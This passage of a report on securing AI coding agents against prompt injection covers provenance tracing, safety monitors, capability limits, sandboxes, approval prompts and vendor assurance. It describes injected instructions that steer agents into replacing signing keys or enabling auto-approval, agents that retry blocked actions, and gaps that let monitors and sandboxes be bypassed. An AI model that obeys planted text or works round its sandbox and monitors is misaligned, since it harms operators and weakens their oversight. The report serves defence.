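Only the last step could connect `git clean -fd` to the remark about leftovers. It relies on one model to predict what another would have done, and NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time. If an attacker planted the same instruction in two files, replacing either one alone would leave the command unchanged, so the test could wrongly conclude that neither file influenced it.

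Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks, half of which contained influence from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases, including 37 of the 40 where the source changed the agent's choice without leaving matching text. It raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as a defence.

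NeuroTaint can't block a command, because it examines the log afterwards. It also reports influence rather than harm, so in the failing-tests session it should flag both the correct repair and the changed key, since test output influenced both. It would be most useful in an investigation, where a developer who discovered the new key could trace it to the output of `pytest` and then look for the tampered file.

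*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also explains an agent's output without blocking anything. It runs beside the agent and needs no access to the model's internals. For each sentence the agent writes, it finds the passage in each input that is closest in meaning, then credits the input with the best match. It attributes whatever the match doesn't account for to the model's own knowledge. Across three models, it identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, but the test used only ten questions, in Chinese, about everyday subjects. Because it looks for similar meaning, it suits reports and summaries better than commands, and would probably miss the link between a remark about leftovers and `git clean -fd`.

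### Checking a proposed action against its sources

ProvenanceGuard can block an action, because it examines each tool call before the harness carries it out. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, designed it for honest misunderstandings. For example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent tries to send Daniel $30. ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check three things:

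- Does the tool help with some part of what the user asked for?
- Does each argument trace back to the user's request or to earlier results?
- Is this the only reasonable interpretation of the request?

If any answer is no, the harness can stop the action and ask the user. Tests by She and colleagues compared this method, ProvenanceGuard, with simply asking a model to judge each action. Averaged over 11 models, ProvenanceGuard reduced the error rate on actions that departed from the user's intent from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer of the tasks that the agent was completing successfully, 13.0% instead of 31.2%.

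She and her colleagues did not consider malicious behaviour, and the second check could even help an attacker. The attacker put the value of the new signing key in the test output, so it traces back perfectly to an earlier result. A trail of evidence doesn't settle whether test output should be allowed to determine the key.

### Logs that someone could have changed

Investigating a finished session requires an accurate log. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and found that few reported any protection against changes to the record. A tamper-evident log would reveal an edit, for instance by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. An attested log would add evidence of which system produced it. This protection is especially important for an agent with shell access, because a planted instruction could lead the agent to edit its own log if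 that log is an ordinary file in the developer's account.

The survey also found that few systems used detailed records for more than one purpose, such as both blocking actions and investigating failures, and that no benchmark in its catalogue tested the whole chain from original source to final action. Wang and colleagues selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better. They also warn that much of the work on blocking and auditing was recent and hadn't been peer reviewed.

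### How an unverified claim comes to look verified

A label that is correct at the start of a session can disappear as agents summarize text and pass it on. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested this with 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only if someone had really authorised them, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. A second model, acting as a safety monitor, decided whether to approve each action. In one version, the monitor read that another agent had made an "unverified" claim that the action was authorised. In the other, it read only that the action was authorised.

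| Monitor | Risky actions approved with the "unverified" marker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% |

The marker didn't help every monitor. Mistral-7B approved all the risky actions even with the marker present. Some of the monitors it did help also became too cautious, including Llama-3.1-8B, which approved fewer safe requests.

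The marker can disappear without an attack. When Hu had models compress claims for storage in memory, between 36% and 90% of the notes omitted that the claim was unverified, depending on the model. In a complete chain, where one model summarized, another compressed the summary for memory and a third decided whether to approve risky actions, approval rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%. A more faithful summarizer preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time, but approval still reached 43% to 48%. Telling the monitor to reject unverified claims was not reliable either, because some models did not follow the instruction and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

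Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, found a similar loss in research agents. They invented 100 claims, each repeated on several web pages that all relied on a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak source in 97 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that to 3. When models read the pages themselves, GPT-4o-mini presented the weak claims as established 96% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

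Claude Code's summaries and its messages between sessions could lose the source of the false note in the same way. Hu recommends that the harness attach a claim's status to it as structured data, rather than rely on each model to repeat the word "unverified". CaMeL's labels can do this across agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planted database instruction that reaches both the agent querying the database and the agent coordinating the work. Both receive it as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted and prevents it from changing either agent's plan.

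Under the propagation rule, a summary takes the least trusted label of anything that went into it. The task of replacing the signing key would therefore stay untrusted however the model worded it, but the developer's own request would also become untrusted if the summary included it. The harness can avoid this by keeping the developer's messages word for word outside the summary, with their own label. LMLineage can shorten long conversations in a similar way, condensing only the documents that recent answers no longer draw on and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

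## Limiting what the agent can do, whatever it has read

An operator who can't tell whether a stranger's text shaped a command can still limit the damage. A planted instruction does harm only if the model proposes the action and the harness then carries it out. Influence is a text's effect on what the model proposes. Authority is the set of actions the harness will carry out for the agent, whatever the model proposes.

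An operator can limit what an agent can do without determining what has influenced it. If the harness blocks the agent from writing to `src/auth/keys.py`, the false note about the signing key can't cause the agent to change that file, even if it leads the model to try. The same limit also prevents the agent from changing the file by mistake.

Some controls that look like limits on an agent only influence its behavior. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt or CLAUDE.md shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If a developer types "don't push" to keep the agent from uploading its changes, Claude Code's automatic check on risky actions will take this into account. But Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if the harness summarizes the conversation and drops the message. A deny rule in the settings stays in force even if that happens.

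*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents resist harmful requests when the only added protection is a set of security rules in the system prompt. Across six models, the rules reduced the success rate of those requests from 67.4% to 43.6%. That is a useful reduction for a few paragraphs of text, but it depended on each model following the rules.

### How CapScope works

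CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built, fixes an agent's authority before the agent reads any file. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text or, like CaMeL and FIDES, track where data came from. Its basic unit is a capability:

Cap[e, φ]

Here e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing), and φ is a true-or-false test on a tool call's arguments. A capability covers a proposed call if the call has effect e and its arguments pass φ. For example, one capability might allow writing to any path inside `src/`.

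The harness keeps each agent's capabilities in a store outside the context, where the model can't read or change them. It works out which file a path leads to before checking whether the agent may access it. It also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover a second command joined to it.

Three rules govern the store:

1. Mint creates authority. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a policy P and freezes the result: ceiling = P(request, file names).
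2. Derive narrows authority when one agent delegates work to another. The delegating agent requests capabilities for its helper, and the harness grants a requested capability c′ only if the ceiling contains some c with c′ ⪯ c. This means that c′ has the same effect as c and a scope no broader: φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for all arguments a.
3. Invoke checks every tool call. A call to tool t with arguments a runs only if the store of the agent that made it contains some Cap[e, φ] for which effect(t) = e and φ(a) is true.

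Only Mint can create authority, and it runs before any file contents or command output reach a model. Text that an agent reads later can change what the agent asks for, but it can't increase the agent's authority. If a task needs more authority, the harness can ask the user to approve one extra capability, which counts as a new Mint.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate this with the failing tests. The ceiling allows agents to read the project, write inside `src/`, and run `pytest` and a type checker. An orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, gives the test run to a "runner" that may read `tests/` and run `pytest`. It gives the repair to a "patcher" that may write source code. The runner reads the false note and tries to replace the signing key, but the harness blocks the attempt because the runner has no write capability. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block it, because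 it would have to allow writing inside `src/` for the repair.

The attack could still succeed indirectly. The runner can report the note to the orchestrator, which might include it in the patcher's instructions. If the patcher is allowed to write anywhere in `src/`, the harness will let it replace the key. Limiting the patcher to the one faulty file would prevent this, but the orchestrator decides what access to request for the patcher after it has read the note.

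### What happened in 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. They planted an instruction to run a project utility or write a project file, neither of which the repair required. The instruction appeared in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times under four sets of limits, with the same model (Qwen3.5-Flash) and team of agents. The planted action left a marker on the disk, so successes were easy to count.

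| Limits on the agents | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the user's own rights | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because it covered familiar dangers such as `sudo` and files containing secrets, but the planted actions looked like ordinary project work.

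CapScope's agents still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those. The three attacks that succeeded all came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if an agent receives broader permissions than its job needs, or if the planted text influences the orchestrator's description of a job so that the harness grants what the attacker wants.

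Agents kept trying after a refusal in 27 of those 34 runs, which partly explains the extra time. A user watching the session could have stopped them. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit and raised the average, while the median was 208 seconds. Only two of the seven failed repairs happened because Mint had left out a permission the task needed.

The test used one model and only small repairs. A large refactoring would be harder to predict from a request and a list of file names. The planted instructions were the same in all four conditions, so none were tailored to CapScope. An attacker who knew about CapScope could target the orchestrator or the patcher.

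### What CapScope can't stop

CapScope can't prevent the misuse of permissions it was right to grant. An agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy a secret from the first to the second. The limits on reading apply only to the file-reading tool, so a search command such as `grep` can look at files elsewhere on the machine. File names are another gap, because a contributor can choose them and the model that predicts permissions receives them. The experiment didn't test attacks through file names.

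Programs that CapScope allows are a bigger problem. Whoever tampered with the test file could have made it overwrite `src/auth/keys.py` directly when `pytest` ran it. CapScope would allow this because it checks the command that starts a program and has no control over what the program does next. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope also needs a process sandbox.

### Process sandboxes

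A process sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program and anything it starts. If the project's tests try to write to the developer's login keys, the write fails, even though the developer's account could normally make it. Filters that match the text of a command are much weaker, because the shell rewrites commands before running them.

Codex and Claude Code use similar sandboxing tools but have different defaults. Codex normally starts with the sandbox on, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Even then it covers only shell commands, so Claude's file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it.

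Two more of Claude Code's defaults can surprise an operator. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to the session's approval rules. An operator can turn off both behaviours with the settings `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandboxing program to put the file tools, servers and hooks behind the same boundary as the commands.

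### Network limits

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that contain passwords, so an operator also needs to control where commands can send data. Codex blocks network access by default. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can connect only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of approved hosts. The list starts empty.

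These limits would probably have stopped the demonstration by Hall and Engelbrecht, in which a setup script fetched a command from a DNS entry and gave the attackers a shell. A sandboxed script could not have directly reached the DNS server or the attackers' machine.

A broad exception can undo the protection. If the operator allows all of github.com, a planted instruction can make the agent send data to the attacker's own repository there. The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination. Anthropic advises using file and network limits together. Without network limits, a misled agent could send out the developer's login keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access.

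### Credentials the agent never holds

The agent can't leak a password it never receives. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the agent a credential limited to repository access.

On the operator's own machine, Claude Code can mask a credential by giving commands a placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts. A stolen placeholder is useless, but a misled agent can still use the credential through the proxy. If the credential permits deleting a repository, the agent could delete it without seeing the credential.

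Credentials should therefore carry few rights and expire quickly. A stolen token that lasts an hour works for at most an hour, while a permanent one works until somebody notices the theft and cancels it. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, go further and give the agent no credentials for its tools. A gateway adds them after approving each action, so the agent can't avoid the check by calling a tool directly. But tokens in their prototype don't expire, so an exact copy of an approved request would pass a second time. To prevent this, they suggest short-lived tokens or a record of used requests.

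### Settings the agent can't edit

These limits are of little use if the agent can switch them off, as Copilot did when a planted instruction led it to turn on automatic approval. In its default mode, Codex makes its own project settings and the version-control directory read-only. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing its settings, hooks, skills and MCP server definitions, even if the user has made the surrounding folder writable.

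Neither vendor's list of protected files includes the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so a command could still leave instructions there for the next session. Claude Code also has a newer gap in its mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside the harness. Any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, mods that Claude writes have turned on in auto mode without asking the user since 9 November 2026. This is another reason for an operator who needs a firm boundary to put the whole harness in a container.

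The table shows how these layers apply to variations on the tampered test file.

| Attempted harm | CapScope | Process sandbox | Network limits | Credentials kept outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note tells the runner to replace the signing key | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The test code overwrites the key itself | No effect | Stops it only if the operator has protected that file | No effect | No effect |
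| The test code changes a shell startup file in the home folder | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The test code sends a cloud password to the attacker | No effect | Stops it only if the operator has blocked reading the password | Stop it, unless the destination is allowed | Stop it |
| The agent uses a token to delete a repository | Stops it if the agent lacks permission for the command | No effect | Stop it only if the host isn't allowed | Stop it only if the token lacks that right |

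The attacker can't forge login tokens until someone deploys the altered code. Even if the operator didn't protect `src/auth/keys.py` in advance, a person who reviews the session's changes before deployment can still stop the attack.

### Human approval as a control

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions normally asked the user before most commands and edits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, so requiring a person's consent limits the agent less than it appears to.

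That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time.

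The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they were probably less careful than they would have been at work, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier does better. But the testers' refusal rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although part of the drop may arise because people who click quickly see more prompts.

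Prompts can also lead people to remove the control. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

People think more carefully about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down for quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read the plans. An operator may get more protection from having a person review the plan and the finished changes than from having them approve a hundred actions in between.

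### What vendors now use in place of constant prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and recent versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

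The classifier sees the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness removes command output from the classifier's input, so text that a stranger has put there can't influence the classifier directly. The harness also removes the agent's explanations, so they can't sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action. CLAUDE.md is a weak point because contributors can often edit a project's copy.

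The review starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the two together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

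Codex offers a similar feature called auto-review, which a user or administrator has to switch on. A separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox, use the network or take other actions that would need approval. If the review fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't happen. OpenAI says the feature changes who reviews these requests but leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

A mistaken approval therefore has different consequences in the two designs. In Codex, it lets one action through, and the operating system still confines everything else. In Claude Code with its default settings, no sandbox confines the commands the classifier approves. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It makes the harness less likely to carry out a harmful action, but it can't guarantee a limit on the agent's authority because it is a model making a judgement.

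Neither reviewer would examine the replacement of the signing key. Both harnesses normally let the agent edit files in the project folder without review. Anthropic's reason is that people can inspect those edits later through version control, but this protects the project only if somebody does so before the code is used.

### The cost in autonomy, and who should choose

Every limit blocks some legitimate work. Ali and colleagues tested a gateway with two simple rules on AgentDojo. An agent could send things only to recipients named in the user's request or listed in the organisation's directory, and it could delete or cancel something only if the request contained a matching word. The gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that would have changed something, and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The researchers replayed recorded actions, so the test doesn't show whether a live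 agent would have found another way to reach the attacker's goal or the user's.

Waiting for people also slows agents down. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to ask permission to fetch a web page. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also says teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it first may already have been more productive.

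A developer who saves this time by turning off prompts may not be the one harmed by a mistake. A forged login token, for example, harms the employer and its customers. The choice should therefore belong to the operator, who bears the consequences. In a company, the organisation should set the outer limit and developers should choose within it, much as CapScope lets agents narrow authority but never widen it.

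OpenAI runs Codex this way internally. Its managed settings enforce the sandbox, allow expected network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators of Claude Code can also require its sandbox, but they can't lock every part of it. A developer's own settings can still exempt particular commands, which then run with the developer's full permissions.

Neither the project nor the agent should make this choice. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start a session in auto mode or with prompts bypassed. Users who never open the settings get the vendor's default. That default would be safer if it included a sandbox, because users who haven't thought about the risk are unlikely to turn one on.

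The right restrictions depend on what the agent can reach. In a disposable container with a copy of the project and no credentials, an agent can reasonably run without asking for approval if someone reviews its changes afterwards. On a laptop that holds login keys, the operator should turn on the sandbox, keep the list of allowed network destinations short and forbid edits to sensitive files. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions.

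An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it is safer to deny actions that need approval. Since 6 November, Claude Code has had a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

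## What assurance a user can reasonably demand

Limits on an agent protect an operator only if they work as the vendor describes, and few operators can check that alone. They need assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence in a stated security property. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them.

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent can't send a customer's files to an unapproved server, and supplies the sandbox's source code and a log of 500 blocked connections as evidence. The vendor argues that all network traffic passes through a proxy, which refuses any host not on the approved list. For Claude Code, this argument would not cover MCP servers and hooks, because they run outside the sandbox. Even if the code were genuine and the log accurate, they would support only a narrower claim about shell commands.

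Plugin4Shell exposed a similar gap, because the marketplaces' claim to pin their plugins rested on an assumption that agents checked the pins.

A careful claim of assurance includes the assumptions it depends on. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that signs and records each request an agent makes to an MCP tool. They call the assurance it provides "conditional execution-layer assurance", because it holds only if nobody has stolen the signing key or taken over the program that runs the model. Knowing these conditions, an operator can ask whether they hold on its own machines.

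### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Use for coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's statement | What the vendor says it does, even on its own servers | Whether the statement is true | Universal |
| Readable code | What the harness could do | Whether the installed program came from that code | Codex, but not Claude Code |
| Signed release | That the vendor's key signed this file | What the file contains | Common |
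| Reproducible release | That the file came from the published code | Whether the code is safe | Rare |
| Public log of releases | That a customer's file is one everybody can inspect | Whether anyone has inspected it | Rare |
| Robustness test | How often the tested attacks succeeded | Attacks nobody tried | Common, in varying detail |
| Outside audit | What an independent examiner found in a given period | Later changes, and anything out of scope | Partial |
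| Hardware attestation | Which software a server is running | Whether that software is safe | Rare |

A vendor's statement is weak evidence, but it is often all an operator has about text added on the vendor's servers. The statement is stronger evidence if outsiders could prove it false. "We add no text to API requests" is more useful than "we value transparency", because one hidden date like the one Willison found would disprove the first.

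### Reproducible builds

OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, but most developers install a finished program. A signature ties that program to OpenAI, but not to the published code. A reproducible build adds the missing link in three steps:

1. The vendor publishes the source code and the exact versions of the compiler and packages that went into the program.
2. An outsider builds the program from the same materials.
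3. The outsider compares the hash of the result with the hash of the vendor's release.

If the hashes match, the release contains what the published code produces. Getting them to match takes work, because compilers often insert the time of the build or the name of a folder into the output.

A reproducible build wouldn't have stopped the Amazon Q attack. An outsider's build from the same public code would have contained the malicious prompt too, so someone would still have had to read the code to find it.

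### Public logs of releases

A vendor could publish one version and send a single customer another, with a valid signature on both. A public log makes this hard to hide. Web browsers already use such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. The usual design is a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one hash, called the root. For four releases, A to D, with H as the hash function:

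root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

The log works as follows:

1. Whenever the log's operator adds a release, it signs and publishes the new root.
2. Before installing C, the customer's updater asks for proof that C is in the log. The proof consists of H(D) and H(H(A), H(B)), from which the updater can compute the root for itself.
3. If the result matches the signed root, the updater installs C. Otherwise it stops.
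4. Independent monitors check that each new root extends the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a proof for a log of a million releases needs only about 20 hashes. Monitors and customers also have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest log operator could show one customer a different tree.

With a public log, the vendor can still publish a bad release, but it has to do so openly. A log wouldn't have flagged the date-line marker, which was in everybody's copy of Claude Code, but it would have preserved every version for later inspection. Zechner could compare old prompts only because the old versions were still available. An ordinary download archive, however, doesn't prove to customers that they all received the same file.

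### Hardware attestation

Reproducible builds and release logs can cover the harness, but an operator can't hash a program on somebody else's server. Hardware attestation is the nearest equivalent. A processor in the server signs a statement about the software it is running:

1. The processor's maker gives each chip a private key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads into a protected area of memory.
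3. The operator's harness sends the server a random number, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs the software's hash, the random number and a new public key. The private half of that key stays inside the protected software.
5. The harness checks the signature and looks for the software's hash in a public log.
6. If both checks pass, the harness encrypts the request with the new key. A server running other software can't read it.

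The hash would have to cover everything that shapes the answer, including the model's weights and any text the server adds. If the software downloads its system prompt after starting, the hash stays the same whatever the prompt contains. Air Security's skill had the same weakness. The operator must also trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several such designs.

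Attestation could give operators assurance about a vendor's server code even when that code is a trade secret. An auditor could examine the code and sign its hash. Operators could then confirm that the server runs the code the auditor examined.

Apple combines attestation with a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI tasks too demanding for its phones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer an equivalent check for ordinary Claude Code or Codex sessions, so users have to rely mainly on the companies' own statements about their servers.

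### Robustness tests and audits

A robustness test can show that an attack works, but it can't show that no attack ever will. What it can do is put a ceiling on the plausible success rate. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that fits the result at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks succeed, a vendor would need to see about 30,000 failed attacks in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to attacks like those in the test. The success rate can jump when an attacker improves, as it did with the stronger Shade attacker.

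An audit can check things that an attack simulation does not, such as who at the vendor can change a system prompt. The auditor and the vendor agree on the claims to check, the auditor examines systems and records, and the report lists any failures. Many cloud companies give business customers a SOC 2 report, a standard audit of a company's controls. A "type 1" report covers how the controls were designed on a given date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over several months. Such a report could confirm that every release needs a second person's approval, the safeguard missing from the Amazon Q release, even if the auditor examined no prompts, so the operator should read the report's scope before its conclusion.

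Independent researchers also check claims uninvited, as Air Security did with plugin pins. They can examine only what they can reach from outside.

### A test of reasonableness

An operator could ask for all of this and more, and a vendor could refuse it all as too expensive or too dangerous. A demand is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- Stake: it concerns a risk the user bears.
- Cost: the vendor can meet it at tolerable cost.
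- Safety: meeting it doesn't create a greater risk.

The stake condition still matters when users can choose another product, because they can avoid only the risks they know about. Nobody can compare two agents on how often they secretly weaken their answers. The condition should also include risks that the user has a duty to manage for others, because the people harmed may not be users. If an agent leaks a hospital's records, for example, the patients suffer most. This broader condition still excludes a competitor who wants to read a vendor's prompt to copy it.

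The cost condition is hard to apply because the vendor knows the costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them. A user can check the vendor's claim by seeing whether a competitor already does what the user is asking. A demand for the harness's prompts passes that check because OpenAI already publishes its own, although publication may suit one company's business better than another's. The vendor's size also matters. A €300,000 audit costs €3 per customer for a vendor with 100,000 customers, but a volunteer project could not afford it. A small budget does not make a product safer, however, so a user may reasonably accept a small vendor's refusal and still decline the product.

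The safety condition is the easiest to abuse, since a vendor can almost always name an attacker who would benefit from disclosure. The vendor should have to show that even the least revealing way of meeting the demand, such as a confidential inspection instead of publication, would be too dangerous. The condition also has to cover risks to everyone. Otherwise one user could demand the rules that catch abusers and gain a little reassurance while leaving all the other users worse off. People will weigh these risks differently, and the test can't settle every dispute, but it does establish what each side has to prove.

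### Applying the test to a hobbyist and a hospital

A hobbyist might use an agent to write a game in a disposable container that holds no passwords, while a hospital's software team might use the same agent to maintain systems that handle patient records.

| Demand | Hobbyist | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all instruction sources | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| The exact prompt text that leaves the machine | Reasonable | Reasonable |
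| The exact text the vendor adds on its servers | Reasonable to ask what it is for, but not for every word | Reasonable in confidence, except for rules that detect abuse |
| Notice before remote changes | A public notice when the change happens is enough | Reasonable, except for urgent fixes |
| The ability to freeze a version | A short delay is enough | Reasonable for a fixed period |
| A log linking commands to sources | A local transcript is enough | Reasonable as a protected record, but not as proof of influence |
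| Attack results stated per number of attempts | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| A guarantee that injection never succeeds | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |

A list of sources is easy to produce because the harness assembles the context and already has most of the information, but it shows only that a channel exists. The list should include the vendor's own additions, which can easily be left out. On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code's telemetry so that, in non-interactive sessions, the hook count reported after a shell command excludes two built-in hooks. This may make a customer's own hooks easier to count, but it also makes the total incomplete.

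The hospital and the hobbyist can both reasonably demand to see the exact text of a request, because it comes from their own machines. A demand to see text added on the server is harder to justify. The hospital has a stronger case because it has more at stake and can sign a confidentiality agreement. For a hobbyist with nothing valuable in the container, knowing that the text exists and what it is for addresses most of the risk. Both users should still learn when a hidden rule has affected an answer.

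Vendors already give notice of some remote and model-related changes. At the end of October, Anthropic announced that it would remove a faster mode for Opus 4.8 on 30 November, which gave users a month to adapt. Anthropic also reports changes to what the model reads in its release notes. For example, notifications about long background commands now show Claude only the beginning and end of the command. With advance notice, a hospital could test its own work against such a change. But if the change fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, delay would be dangerous, so the vendor should act first and explain promptly.

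Whether a user can freeze a version already depends on the type of customer. When Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic moved individual subscribers who had chosen Fable 5.1 to the setting that follows the current Fable model. Business plans move only when the organisation allows it. Users can switch back with one command. A permanent freeze would be too expensive, because old models occupy costly hardware, and unsafe, because old harnesses keep their flaws. A hospital could reasonably ask for six months of a fixed harness and model, with security fixes delivered separately. The vendor could still change what its servers add, unless the agreement covered those additions too.

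A harness can record the context behind each command, so a user can reasonably demand a log of it, but nobody can yet reliably trace which passage caused the command. A hospital should ask how a system produced a record and how well that record resists later changes, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate properties. A tool call copied directly by the harness is stronger evidence than a link that another model inferred afterwards, even if both are in a log that nobody can alter.

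The system built by Jamshidi and colleagues suggests that the record can be protected without much overhead. For each tool call, it creates a manifest containing the visible request, technical details such as the tool and its permitted scope, and a timestamp. Ordinary code checks the manifest against a policy, signs it, verifies the signature before the tool runs, and adds it to a Merkle log. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds, even on small devices. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, replayed or otherwise invalid manifests, so a few may have got through. A manifest also doesn't identify the text that led the model to make the request.

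The log also omits requests that the system refuses. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. A hospital's log should therefore include refusals. The log will also contain whatever the agent read, possibly including patient records and passwords. The hospital should store it on its own systems, restrict access and set a date for deletion, because otherwise the log could create a greater risk than the one it addresses.

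A user can reasonably demand attack success rates by number of attempts, because a vendor that has run the test already has the figures, and a success rate doesn't reveal how an attack works. The vendor should also state what kind of attacker it used, what task the agent was doing and which model answered. A hospital may want tests on tasks like its own, since an average can hide a scenario where the agent is more vulnerable, but it may have to pay for them.

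A user can't reasonably demand a guarantee against all prompt injection, because nobody knows how to provide one for a general coding agent. A false guarantee would be dangerous if it persuaded an operator to turn off the sandbox. David C advises customers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

Narrower guarantees can be reasonable. A vendor could promise that the agent can't write outside a given folder, whatever the model reads, because ordinary code can enforce that limit. It could also promise compensation after a successful attack, without having to prevent every attack. The price it charged for that promise would give some idea of its confidence. But compensation can't make leaked medical records private again. David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a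 good use for a language model. For the hospital, that could mean giving the agent access to test data but not to the live records.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making some of these demands legal duties. It covers "products with digital elements", which include commercial software, so it very probably covers an agent harness sold in the EU. It also covers remote processing that a product needs to work. This may include the vendor's model servers, though to what extent is less certain.

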